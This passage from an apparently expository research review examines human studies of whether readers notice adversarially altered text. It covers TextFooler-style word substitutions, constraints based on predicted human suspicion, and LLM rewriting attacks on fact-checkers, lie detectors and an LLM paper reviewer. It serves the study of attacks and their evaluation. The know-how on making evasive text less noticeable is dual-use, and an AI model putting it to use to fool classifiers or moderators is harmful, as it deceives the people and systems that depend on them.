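The paper reports no reader ratings, but the researchers inspected the rewrites themselves and found problems that make the success rates less meaningful. Rewritten hate speech was often less hateful. For example, one tweet rates somebody out of ten with a sexist insult. The generated instructions told the attacking model to make it "respectful and non-objectifying", and the model replaced the insult with "this person". A classifier would arguably be right not to flag the rewritten tweet. Spam often lost its links and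 phone numbers, though an attacker could put those back. When Llama 3 judged similarity, it also gave high scores to short fragments of the original.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, April 2026) restricts the attacker further, to ten queries and only true-or-false verdicts. It targets fact-checking systems that search for evidence before they decide. One model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first model's instructions after each failure. Every rewrite must meet two similarity thresholds and pass two checks, one by GPT-4o that the core assertion is unchanged and one by a smaller model that the text is coherent.

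The attack succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against three modern systems. People helped set the similarity thresholds, using 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, but nobody rated the attack's outputs, which Bethany and colleagues list as future work. Such ratings would be worth collecting because successful rewrites relied on words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", and a false statement that something happened can become defensible once it says that the thing reportedly happened. Roth and colleagues had to ban a similar kind of hedging from their generator. The rewrites had lower average perplexity than the originals (73 to 111, against 207), suggesting that they were more fluent.

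Two other studies from 2026 did have people judge their outputs. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) rewrites abstracts to influence a language model that reviews scientific papers, so its victim is not a classifier in the usual sense. Annotators scored the attack's abstracts about as highly as ordinary paraphrases for meaning and naturalness.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, October 2026) compared Llama 3.3 with human volunteers at rewording personal accounts to fool a lie detector. Each had up to ten attempts per account to change the classification given by the detector, which was based on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. Llama made lies pass as truth 91% of the time, compared with 53% for the volunteers. It made true accounts look like lies 4% of the time,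 compared with 52% for the volunteers.

A separate group of 349 people rated how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. They rated Llama's rewrites as highly as the originals, but the volunteers' rewrites lower. Pfründer and colleagues discarded the 70 lowest-rated of the volunteers' rewrites, almost a quarter of them. This check is loose because a short summary leaves out most of the details that a rewrite could change. Llama and the volunteers were both told to keep the text natural, but the raters were asked only whether it fitted the summary.

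## Two studies of whether readers notice altered text

Human raters in attack papers mostly judge labels, meaning or naturalness, and often see the original next to the altered version. Morris and colleagues (2020) and Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) instead asked readers whether a computer had altered the text. The first study covered one attack and the second covered nine.

### The test of 2020

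Morris and colleagues examined whether texts from TextFooler and an older genetic attack met three of their four constraints (meaning, grammar and lack of suspicion). They left out the fourth, overlap with the original, because software can measure it. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge meaning and suspicion, taking 100 texts from each combination of attack and dataset and collecting ten answers per text.

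People asked to rate how "similar" two passages are tend to give high marks to any pair that shares most of its words. The workers were therefore asked instead to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose. For half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker also found more errors in the altered version than in the original, including some that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

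The suspicion test covered only TextFooler, and it used only short film reviews because long texts take too much time to judge. Workers saw a shuffled mix of original and altered reviews and marked each as real or computer-altered.

| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 814 | 186 |
| Altered reviews | 430 | 570 |

Morris and colleagues summarise this test with a single figure, 69.2%, the share of the 2,000 judgements that were correct, or (814 + 570) / 2,000. The workers called 57% of the altered reviews computer-altered, and 18.6% of the originals. Readers could easily mistake the 69.2% for the share of altered reviews that aroused suspicion, because the paper lists it in a row labelled "Non-suspicion %".

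Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the 2020 study as a survey of ten participants. They probably misread it, because ten is the number of answers per text, and Morris and colleagues limited how many answers one worker could give.

An average of 57% could mean that every altered review fooled about four judges in ten, or that 43% of the reviews fooled every judge and the rest fooled none. An attacker who can choose which texts to send would much prefer the second case. Morris and colleagues say that workers reliably identified some altered reviews while others passed as real, so the actual result lies somewhere between these two cases.

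### Thresholds that match human judgement

Morris and colleagues then looked for automatic thresholds that people would agree with. They had workers rate whether swapping one word for another would usually keep a sentence's meaning, and used the ratings to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9 (TextFooler's own limit is 0.5). Keeping that minimum, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate them. The average rating reached "agree" at 0.98. This figure is not comparable with the 0.95 that R&R had to meet, because it was measured with a version of BERT tuned for similarity, while R&R's was measured with USE.

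TextFooler's search, run with these thresholds and a grammar checker, became much less successful:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. On short film reviews, the attack would have succeeded 52.9% of the time without the word threshold, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker. Checking grammar therefore barely reduced the attack's success rate once the other two limits were in place.

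Judges also found the stricter attack's reviews less suspicious, although none of the new limits measures suspicion. They were right 58.8% of the time about these reviews. When half the texts are altered, doubling the accuracy and subtracting 100 gives the gap, in percentage points, between how often judges say "altered" for altered texts and how often they say it for originals. The gap was 38 points for TextFooler and, if the repeat test used the same even mix, about 18 points for the stricter version. In one review, TextFooler had changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while the stricter attack wrote "some clever traits".

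Part of this improvement may come from selection. The stricter attack succeeds on about one in eight of the reviews that TextFooler can alter, and these may be reviews that needed only one mild swap. A fairer comparison would use only reviews on which both attacks succeeded.

### A questionnaire in three parts

Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 adults, about half through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and the rest through universities and social media. They ran nine word-based attacks on classifiers for long film reviews, short film reviews and Yelp reviews, and kept texts of at most 50 words. At the start of the questionnaire, they told participants that a program might have replaced some words, but they did not mention synonyms or say how the program chose replacements.

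- **Part one** showed ten texts one at a time, five original and five altered, and never two versions of the same text. Participants chose the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and decided whether a human had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they chose "computer-altered", they marked the words they suspected.
- **Part two** showed four more altered texts and gave the number of changed words in each. Participants had to mark exactly that many.
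- **Part three** showed the same four texts next to their originals and asked whether the changes had added grammar errors or lost the meaning.

Participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. In the table, clarity and preserved meaning are average ratings on a scale of 1 to 4. FGA and IGA are genetic attacks, and Kuleshov is an early word-swapping attack named after its first author.

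| Attack | Judged computer-altered | Label kept | Clarity, read alone | Meaning preserved, read with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 46.5% | 84.2% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| IGA | 59.1% | 87.5% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 71.1% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 86.8% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
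| PWWS | 65.5% | 74.8% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| Original texts | 21.4% | 88.8% | 3.44 | |

The spread across attacks, from 46.55% to 68.5%, comes partly from the study's design. FGA and IGA change at most 20% of a text's words, while the study included texts from the other seven attacks with up to 40% changed. Suspicion rose with the share of changed words. Each attack's figure is also based on only about 90 to 230 judgements, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable.

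The overall 60.33% depends on the same mix. By the published counts, about 63% of the judgements in part one concerned texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose this spread to study the effect of the amount of change, and acknowledge that attacks in use may produce a different one. TextFooler usually changes around 13% to 15% of words, so the 60.33% probably overstates how often readers would notice a typical attack's output.

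Participants chose the same label as the dataset for 71.86% of altered texts and 88.78% of originals, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. According to the paper's summary, people would put 28.14% of altered texts in a different class, but this figure doesn't subtract the 11.22% of originals on which participants also disagreed with the dataset. The difference in agreement between altered and original texts was not statistically significant for FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler.

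BAE and CLARE, which take their substitutes from a masked language model, raised less suspicion than most but kept the label only 55.4% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from choosing between positive and negative at random. GBDA's "talks with Barcelona" failed in the same way. BERT-Attack also uses a masked language model, but its texts were conspicuous and not especially faithful to the originals.

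### Finding the changed words

Participants found 45.28% of the changed words unaided and 52.38% when they knew how many to look for. In part one, they marked words only in texts they had already called computer-altered, so the 45.28% excludes the altered texts they failed to identify. If every changed word in those texts counts as missed, participants found about 27% of all the changed words.

Guessing would have found roughly 23% of the changed words in part two on average, if the published size ranges are a fair guide. That is the average share of words changed, and someone who marks as many words at random as were changed can expect to find the same share of the changes. For example, marking five words at random in a 20-word text with five changed words will find a quarter of them on average. Readers did about twice as well as guessing, but they still missed nearly half of the changes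 while deliberately looking for them.

### A grammar result that may be reversed

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that grammar errors do not make readers suspicious, but the question printed in their paper points to the opposite conclusion. The question is "Does the text respect grammar rules?" Participants called 44.6% of altered texts computer-altered when they answered "yes" and 73.0% when they answered "no". Dyrmishi and colleagues take "yes" to mean that the reader saw errors. On that wording, "yes" means that the reader found the grammar correct, so bad grammar goes with suspicion, as one would expect.

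Reversing the coding of the answers would also remove two other oddities. In the reported results, BERT-Attack had the lowest share of texts with errors when participants read them alone (23.7%) but the highest share with added errors when they saw the originals (55.4%), while CLARE had the highest share in the first case (53.8%) and the lowest in the second (16.4%). Participants also reportedly found fewer errors as attacks changed more words, although a grammar checker found more. The paper concludes that people and software judge grammar differently. I think it's more likely that the answers were coded the wrong way round, which anyone can check because the raw data is public.

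The result for clarity does not have this problem. Participants thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", barely above the 21.43% for original texts. Each participant answered the two questions in quick succession, so one answer may have influenced the other. Still, altered texts that made sense seem to have had a good chance of passing as originals.

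### Reading a detection rate

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate next to it. A reader who calls everything altered detects 100% of attacks. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes with a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of altered texts that readers call altered, $F$ is the share of originals that they call altered, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The measure assumes that every text arouses some suspicion, and that a reader says "altered" when that suspicion passes a personal cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes both $H$ and $F$ but leaves $d'$ the same. A $d'$ of 0 means that readers cannot tell altered texts from originals.

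*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), a paper on defending classifiers, includes a small study in which machine-learning graduate students judged 250 yes-or-no questions with accompanying passages. TextFooler had altered 167 of them.

| Test | Altered texts called altered | Originals called altered | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 57.0% | 18.6% | 1.07 |
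| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 60.3% | 21.4% | 1.05 |
| Graduate students | 29% | 6% | 1.00 |

All three groups were about equally good at telling altered texts from originals, as measured by $d'$. The students detected about half as many of the altered texts as the other readers because they were less willing to call a text altered. They could also answer "unsure", and did so for 17% of the altered texts and 12% of the originals. The close match in $d'$ is partly luck, because the students wrongly flagged only five of the 83 originals (6%), and two more false alarms would have lowered their $d'$ to about 0.8.

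The same problem affects a comparison within the 2023 study. Participants with professional-level English called 64.6% of altered texts computer-altered, compared with 57.0% of native speakers and 54.8% of people with limited English. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the professional group as both more suspicious and more accurate. However, the published breakdown has no false-alarm rates for the three groups, so the professional group's higher rate could reflect greater accuracy, greater suspicion or both.

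Like software detectors, readers would raise mostly false alarms if few texts were altered. Judges in the 2020 test were right 75.4% of the time when they said "computer-altered", but this would fall to about 14% if only one review in twenty were altered.

### What changes when readers know

In both studies, readers learned from the question that a computer might have altered the text, a warning that ordinary readers don't get. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 people read an email written by ChatGPT and rate its supposed sender. People who heard nothing about AI rated the sender as favourably as those who were told that a person had written every word. Mentioning that AI might have written the email lowered the ratings by half a standard deviation.

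A warning can also make people better at the task. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 participants managed 50 emails, and only half knew the study was about phishing. The informed half handled phishing emails better and took longer to decide. They were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, not just more willing to call an email phishing.

Neither experiment used adversarial text, and Zhu and Molnar measured impressions of a person rather than detection. But both suggest that a casual reader would notice less than the 57% or 60% in the surveys. Content moderators and staff with phishing training are probably closer to the surveyed readers. A study could measure the difference by leaving half of its participants uninformed and asking them afterwards whether anything seemed odd.

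Showing participants the original text also changes the task. CLARE's texts had the second-highest clarity rating when participants read them alone, but tied for the lowest rating on preserved meaning when participants saw them beside the originals. A side-by-side test can establish whether an edit changed the meaning, but it makes every edit visible, including those nobody would otherwise have questioned. It measures adversarial closeness, and a low score does not imply that readers would find the text suspicious on its own.

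### Whole-sentence rewrites

Both studies tested word-level attacks, and Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that people may perceive insertions and deletions differently. The results do not obviously carry over to paraphrases. Readers tended to be more suspicious when more words were changed and less suspicious when the text was clear, but a full rewrite can change most of the words and still be perfectly clear. The share of changed words probably matters only because each forced substitution may sound wrong.

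Papers on larger edits have generally not measured whether readers notice the changes. *T3* (2019), which includes a sentence-level attack, calls its adversarial texts "much less noticeable by humans". Its 533 crowd workers chose which texts were of better quality and performed the classifier's task, but the paper does not report whether they suspected tampering. *AdvExpander* (2020) adds words to a text without replacing any. On long film reviews, raters scored its output 2.65 for naturalness, close to the 2.69 for originals and above TextFooler's 2.57. These scores are encouraging for the attack, but they are for texts that keep all their original wording. The lie-detector study by Pfründer and colleagues used rewrites of whole accounts, but its raters judged only whether each one fitted a summary.

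*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) tested whether readers could recognise ordinary machine-written text. They did so 58.4% of the time, and only 44.6% when the content was legitimate rather than disinformation. Participants who were more familiar with fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate. These results suggest that fluent machine prose is hard to spot, but they are only indirect evidence about attacks, because the texts were not optimised to fool a classifier. Searching for wording that fools a classifier can leave traces, such as the "but there is something" that the trained paraphraser attached to its film reviews.

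A test of rewrites would therefore need three sets of texts: originals, ordinary paraphrases from the same language model, and paraphrases that the attack selected for fooling the classifier. Each participant would see only one version of any text. Comparing the first two sets would show how noticeable machine paraphrasing is in general, and comparing the last two would show how much the attack's selection changes that.

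## Predicted human suspicion as a limit on the attack

Tonni and colleagues collected graded ratings of suspicion rather than yes-or-no answers about tampering, which don't distinguish a review with one slightly odd word from a review full of nonsense. They trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to give TextFooler a new hard constraint, so that the attack discarded any rewrite the model predicted readers would find suspicious. Earlier attacks had constrained similarity, fluency or the number of changes, but not suspicion itself.

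### Ratings from 1 to 5

The study used 603 short film reviews, each with four altered versions. Three came from the word-substitution attacks TextFooler, BAE and a genetic attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues called FGA. The fourth came from Pruthi, an attack that introduces typing errors. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one text at a time and never two versions of the same review. They rated each text from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

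| Text | BERT's accuracy | Rated 4 or 5 | Mean suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90.9% | 17% | 2.05 |
| Genetic attack | 43.0% | 22% | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 16.0% | 21% | 2.24 |
| Pruthi | 51.8% | 30% | 2.55 |
| BAE | 31.3% | 35% | 2.68 |

All the average ratings are on the human side of 3, which means "uncertain". TextFooler did the most damage to the classifier, yet its reviews were rated only 0.19 points more suspicious than the originals, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The BAE and Pruthi reviews were clearly more suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues had found TextFooler more suspicious than BAE, and Tonni and colleagues do not know why the results differ.

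Pruthi's result is also surprising, because a typo like "gaced" looks like an honest mistake, yet reviews with typing errors aroused more suspicion on average than reviews with TextFooler's odd synonyms. Several typos may arouse suspicion where one would not, and the settings let Pruthi alter up to half the words.

Three workers rated each of 315 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. For three raters, the measure of disagreement equals a third of the gap between the highest and lowest score, so it runs from 0 to 1.33. The average was 0.61, which Tonni and colleagues describe as a little under halfway between perfect agreement and maximal disagreement. Three scores drawn at random from the study's overall distribution would give about 0.70, so the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. All three gave the same score on only 43 texts, and on 23 texts one rater chose 1 while another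 chose 5. These counts imply that two people's scores for the same text would correlate at no more than about 0.3.

Careless crowd workers probably don't fully explain the disagreement, because three of the researchers' colleagues disagreed slightly more (0.65) when they rated 75 texts. All three were native speakers who did not know the study's purpose.

The workers did not know that four in five of the texts were altered. In a smaller survey, the researchers told participants that altered texts outnumbered originals. This warning raised average suspicion of both altered and original texts but did not make participants better at telling them apart, as the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.37 to 0.22.

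### Comparing the ratings with the earlier surveys

In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants identified 60.33% of altered texts as computer-altered. Tonni and colleagues compared their own ratings with this figure. Counting only ratings of 4 and 5 as suspicious gives 27%, which they call "ridiculously low". Counting every rating above 1 gives 69%, which they consider closer to the survey result.

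However, the 69% covers originals as well as altered texts. If every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, readers flagged 71% of altered texts and 61% of originals, nearly three times the share of originals flagged in the earlier survey. This threshold also counts ratings of 2, which meant "probably written by a human". The table adds $d'$, which measures how well readers tell altered texts from originals and is calculated from the published counts.

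| Ratings counted as suspicious | Altered texts flagged | Originals flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 71% | 61% | 0.26 |
| 3 to 5 | 36% | 24% | 0.36 |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 5 only | 9% | 3% | 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no answers, Dyrmishi and colleagues | 60% | 21% | 1.05 |

No cut-off gives a result close to the earlier one. Dyrmishi and colleagues included many heavily altered texts, which could account for part of the difference. That does not explain the gap with the 2020 test by Morris and colleagues, which used TextFooler on reviews from the same collection and gave a $d'$ of 1.07. For TextFooler alone, the graded ratings give a $d'$ between 0.11 and 0.33, depending on the cut-off. Either the readers in the newer study saw much milder rewrites, or their ratings contain far more noise.

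### Similarity metrics barely track suspicion

Tonni and colleagues then compared the ratings with automatic metrics of how close an altered text is to its original. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while MeaningBERT, a neural network, estimates how much of the meaning is preserved. If readers became more suspicious the less a text resembled its original, the correlations between the ratings and these metrics would be strongly negative.

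| Metric | Lowest and highest average among the four attacks | Correlation with suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.75 to 0.87 | −0.06 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.88 to 0.94 | −0.06 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.984 to 0.986 | −0.09 |
| MeaningBERT | 0.875 to 0.878 | 0.02 |
| BLEURT | 0.13 to 0.49 | −0.14 |

Even BLEURT, the best of them, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in suspicion. The researchers conclude that suspicion is a separate dimension of quality, which is plausible because a reader who never sees the original cannot judge how much a text differs from it. But the near-zero correlations could also have other causes.

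One reason for the weak correlations is noise in the human ratings, which makes the metrics look somewhat worse than they are. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.3 or less, even a metric that predicted the average reader perfectly could reach a correlation of only about 0.55 with single ratings. A correlation of −0.06 is still very weak, though.

Another explanation is that the four attacks produce texts with similar scores, especially on BERTScore and MeaningBERT. Correlations shrink when the items compared are nearly alike. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) examined this problem in machine translation in *Tangled up in BLEU*. Metrics in that field often correlate with human judgement at 0.8 or more across all the competing systems, but for one metric on English–German translation, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01 when they left out two outlying systems. They suggest that a metric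 may appear to fail on a small group of systems because those systems barely differ in quality.

The narrow range can explain only part of the result for adversarial texts. If a metric correlated with suspicion at 0.5 over a wide variety of texts, reducing its spread to a third would still leave a correlation of about 0.19. The spread would have to shrink to a tenth for the correlation to fall to 0.06. BLEURT's correlation is also weak, even though its averages differ widely between attacks. BLEU's averages even differ in the wrong direction. The genetic attack has the lowest BLEU score of the four attacks and the lowest suspicion, while Pruthi has the highest BLEU score and aroused much more suspicion.

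The published overall averages for BLEU and ROUGE also add up only if they include each original's comparison with itself. If the correlations also include these comparisons, both metrics had a perfect score for every original, and their range was not so narrow.

Such metrics can track a different human judgement even when edits are small. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) compared metrics with human ratings of how well altered sentences kept their meaning. Even among texts with the same number of changed words, chrF, which counts shared strings of characters, had correlations of 0.49 to 0.59 with the ratings. Those raters judged similarity to the original, which is what chrF measures. The contrast supports the idea that suspicion is a different quality from similarity.

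The narrow range is also the range that matters to an attack designer, because the search chooses among candidates that have already passed similar filters. A better test would compare several rewrites of the same review. Some originals look strange before any attack, and a metric that measures only distance from the original cannot detect that. When the ratings cover many different reviews, this strangeness partly hides any accuracy the metric has.

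The comparison leaves out USE similarity and perplexity. Perplexity might predict suspicion better than the metrics in the table, because it does not depend on the original.

### A model that predicts the ratings

The suspicion predictor averages the outputs of two models. One is BERT, fine-tuned to read a text and predict its rating. The other is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses 322 numbers per text:

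- 300 from word vectors that represent the text's vocabulary
- 18 from methods for detecting adversarial texts
- two grammar scores
- the share of words changed
- a suspicion rating from OpenAI's GPT-4.

The models learned from about 2,700 texts with one rating each. Tonni and colleagues tested them on the 315 texts with three ratings, using the median as the correct answer. BERT's predictions correlated with the medians at 0.396 and the random forest's at 0.456. Averaging the two models' predictions raised the correlation to 0.515, with a typical error of about 1.1 points. That error is larger than the 0.63-point gap between the originals and BAE, the attack that produced the most suspicious texts.

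The correlation is respectable given how little the raters agreed, but it is the highest of 22 results in the published comparison. Two other models that, like the random forest, build their predictions from decision trees reached only 0.20 and 0.11 with the same numbers.

The predictor was less accurate on word substitutions than it was overall. The correlation was 0.50 for originals and 0.49 for Pruthi, but 0.37 for TextFooler, 0.22 for the genetic attack and 0.15 for BAE, the attack that readers found most suspicious.

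Tonni and colleagues also trained BERT on the ratings of one type of text at a time. The model trained only on original reviews predicted suspicion of TextFooler's reviews better (0.29) than the one trained on TextFooler's reviews (0.04). They take this as a hint that more ratings of ordinary human text would improve the predictor. The result also suggests that much of what the predictor learns is which reviews sounded odd before the attack, which an attack can do little about.

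GPT-4's ratings helped as an input but were a poor substitute for human ratings. In one example, GPT-4 did not recognise the joke in an unaltered review that says a film will leave most viewers "yawning with admiration", and gave it a 4 on the grounds that people do not usually yawn at something they admire.

### Adding the prediction to TextFooler

With $\hat{s}$ for predicted suspicion, the new constraint is

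$$\hat{s}(x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat{s}_{\text{BERT}}(x') + \hat{s}_{\text{forest}}(x')\big) \le 2.5.$$

TextFooler keeps its existing limits and must also keep predicted human suspicion below a threshold. The threshold is above the average human ratings of both the original texts and TextFooler's rewrites, so it should affect only the most suspicious rewrites.

The experiment began with 61 reviews altered by TextFooler whose predicted suspicion was above 2.5. The constrained attack found a less suspicious alternative for 42 of them and none for the other 19. The published percentage for this step is 80.3%, but 42 out of 61 is 68.9%. The preprint by Tonni and colleagues supports the counts, because its three groups of texts add up to the same totals. The attack succeeded less often on more suspicious texts, finding alternatives for 28 of the 34 least suspicious, 13 of the next 21, and only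 one of the six most suspicious.

The researchers then dropped another 19 texts, leaving 23, because the predicted suspicion of the new version was more than 0.2 points below that of the human original. They considered such scores implausible, since swapping words by computer is unlikely to make a review look more human. Removing these texts was sensible for a test of the method, but the predictor probably misjudged the new text in almost half of the 42 apparent improvements. The trained paraphraser exploited its automatic checks in a similar way. An attacker who used the constraint without this extra filter would send the 19 texts too.

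Workers then chose which version in each of the 23 pairs looked human-written, with five votes per pair. The constrained version won 18 pairs and lost five. A split this uneven would be unlikely if readers had no preference (p = 0.0106). Because the sample is small, the true share of wins could be anywhere from about 56% to 93%.

In a separate survey with the 1-to-5 scale, mean suspicion fell from 2.61 for the TextFooler versions to 2.26 for the constrained ones, so these unusually bad texts ended up close to the TextFooler average of 2.24. The predicted average drop was 0.63, nearly twice the actual 0.35, although the two figures may cover different sets of texts. If each text received only one rating, a difference of 0.35 between two sets of 23 could easily be chance, so the paired choices are stronger evidence.

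Three published examples show how uneven the improvement is:

| Original | TextFooler | Constrained version | Votes for the constrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the skirmishes for power" | "the intermingled for power" | "the struggles for power" | 5 of 5 |
| "seems to pursue" | "seems to sues" | "seems to undertaken" | 3 of 5 |
| "make chan's action sequences boring" | "… uninspiring" | "… tedium" | 2 of 5 |

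In the last example, the predicted suspicion was 3.17 for "uninspiring", 2.51 for the original and 2.38 for "tedium". Most readers preferred "uninspiring", which, unlike "tedium", fits the grammar. The 0.2 rule did not remove the "tedium" version because its score was only 0.13 below the original's.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from predicting suspicion. The researchers selected texts that were probably worse than TextFooler's usual output, so almost any other successful rewrite might have looked better. A fairer control would replace each text with a randomly chosen alternative that also fools the classifier. Another would use a perplexity limit that excludes the same number of texts, which would show whether the predictor is worth the extra work of running several detection methods and a request to GPT-4 to check every candidate with all 322 numbers.

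The raters did not judge whether the constrained reviews kept their meaning or label. All the texts were English film reviews, and the constraint was used only to select among word substitutions. Tonni and colleagues expect that suspicion could matter for paraphrases too, but a predictor trained on misspellings and forced synonyms may not detect what makes a fluent paraphrase look strange.

### Closeness to the original

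In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (November 2025), the same researchers, Tonni, Faustini and Dras, turned to side-by-side comparison. They showed workers an original text and its TextFooler version with the changed words in colour, and the workers rated how close the two were from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different).

They rated TextFooler's versions of the 603 film reviews from the suspicion study and 1,800 customer reviews from the website Trustpilot. The Trustpilot classifier predicts whether the writer is male or female, and TextFooler lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 8.8%. A writer who wants to hide personal details could use the attack in this setting. Such a writer has the original text and wants the new version to remain true to it, so closeness to the original is a natural goal.

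Average closeness was 2.94 for the film reviews and 2.82 for the Trustpilot reviews. Raters judged the film reviews much more harshly when they could see the originals. They had given 69% of TextFooler's versions a 1 or 2 for suspicion, but only 42% a 1 or 2 for closeness. A version can also score better on closeness than on suspicion. Changing "a markedly inactive film city" to "a markedly idling film city" earned a 1 for closeness and a 4 for suspicion.

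The two ratings of the film reviews correlate at 0.58. That is oddly high, since two different people's suspicion ratings of the same text would correlate at 0.3 at most. The reason is not clear from the published figures, but some workers may have given both ratings of a review.

### Names, inflections and foreign words

Tonni and colleagues noticed three kinds of change that kept appearing in the more suspicious texts of their first study. They counted these changes in the Trustpilot reviews and compared the average closeness ratings, where a higher rating means less similar.

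| Change | Example | Texts | Average closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "the us and china" becomes "the us and porcelain" | 100 | 3.12 |
| Inflection or part of speech | "technical salesperson" becomes "technician salesperson" | 598 | 2.84 |
| Foreign word | "bill" becomes "lois", French for "laws" | 22 | 2.78 |
| All texts | | 1,800 | 2.82 |

Of the three kinds of change, only changed names had a significant effect, adding about 0.3 points when the researchers considered all three together. Wrong inflections had almost no effect. With only 22 texts, the effect of foreign words is too uncertain to judge. Together, the three kinds of change explain about 0.5% of the variation in ratings of how close or distant a rewrite seemed.

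The Flesch Reading Ease formula, which scores readability from the lengths of words and sentences, did not help to predict human suspicion. It rated 56% of the altered reviews as harder to read than their originals. But in one published pair, a review rated 3 for closeness lost 58 points of readability, while a review rated 5 lost 30.

### Testing the new constraints

The researchers turned all three observations into hard constraints for TextFooler. The first uses name-recognition software to reject any candidate that changes the name of a person, place or organisation. The second rejects replacements whose part of speech does not fit the original word. The researchers also gave the search extra candidates that only inflect the original word differently. The last constraint uses a language detector to reject words that do not appear to be English.

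They applied the constraints to the 449 Trustpilot reviews whose TextFooler versions had received a 4 or 5 and had workers rate the new versions. The rating improved for 247 of them (55%). Across all 1,800 reviews, the reported average fell from 2.82 to 2.54, although the published counts give 2.59.

The size of the individual improvements is also uncertain. Tonni and colleagues report that 103 texts moved from a rating of 4 to 1, but their totals contradict this, because the number of texts rated 1 rises by only 20. The totals fit almost exactly if their breakdown of the changes lists how many points each rating fell instead of the new rating, in which case those 103 texts moved from 4 to 3.

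For each review, the researchers kept the new version if its rating was better and otherwise kept TextFooler's, so the average could not have got worse, whatever the constraints did. They had also chosen the 449 reviews for their poor ratings, and nobody rated the unchanged versions again. A text that gets a 5 from an unusually strict rater will probably get a lower score from the next rater, even if the text is the same.

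This matters a lot here because the Trustpilot raters agreed so little. Their average disagreement was 0.62, while scores drawn at random from the overall distribution would give about 0.56. If the ratings were pure noise, about 79% of the 449 texts would get a better score the second time, but only 55% did. The constraints may have stopped the attack from succeeding on some texts, which would lower the 55%, but the paper does not report how often this happened. The experiment therefore does not show that the constraints helped. Rating both versions of each review afresh would have been a fairer test.

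The name rule works as intended in the published examples. With the constraints, "china" stays "china" in the sentence about importing cables, although "cables" becomes "telegrams" and "i decided" becomes "u decided". The rating improves from 5 to 3. In another review, TextFooler changes the car hire company Alamo to Lubbock, a city in Texas. The constrained version keeps the name but calls the staff "servants". The language rule does not block "marchand", French for "merchant", as a replacement for "salesperson".

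Keeping names matters most to a reader who has the original. Someone who reads only "lubbock provided great serves" cannot tell that the company was Alamo, and would more likely notice the odd word "serves". The second study did not ask readers to judge the constrained texts without the originals, so it is unknown whether the new rules make the texts less suspicious.
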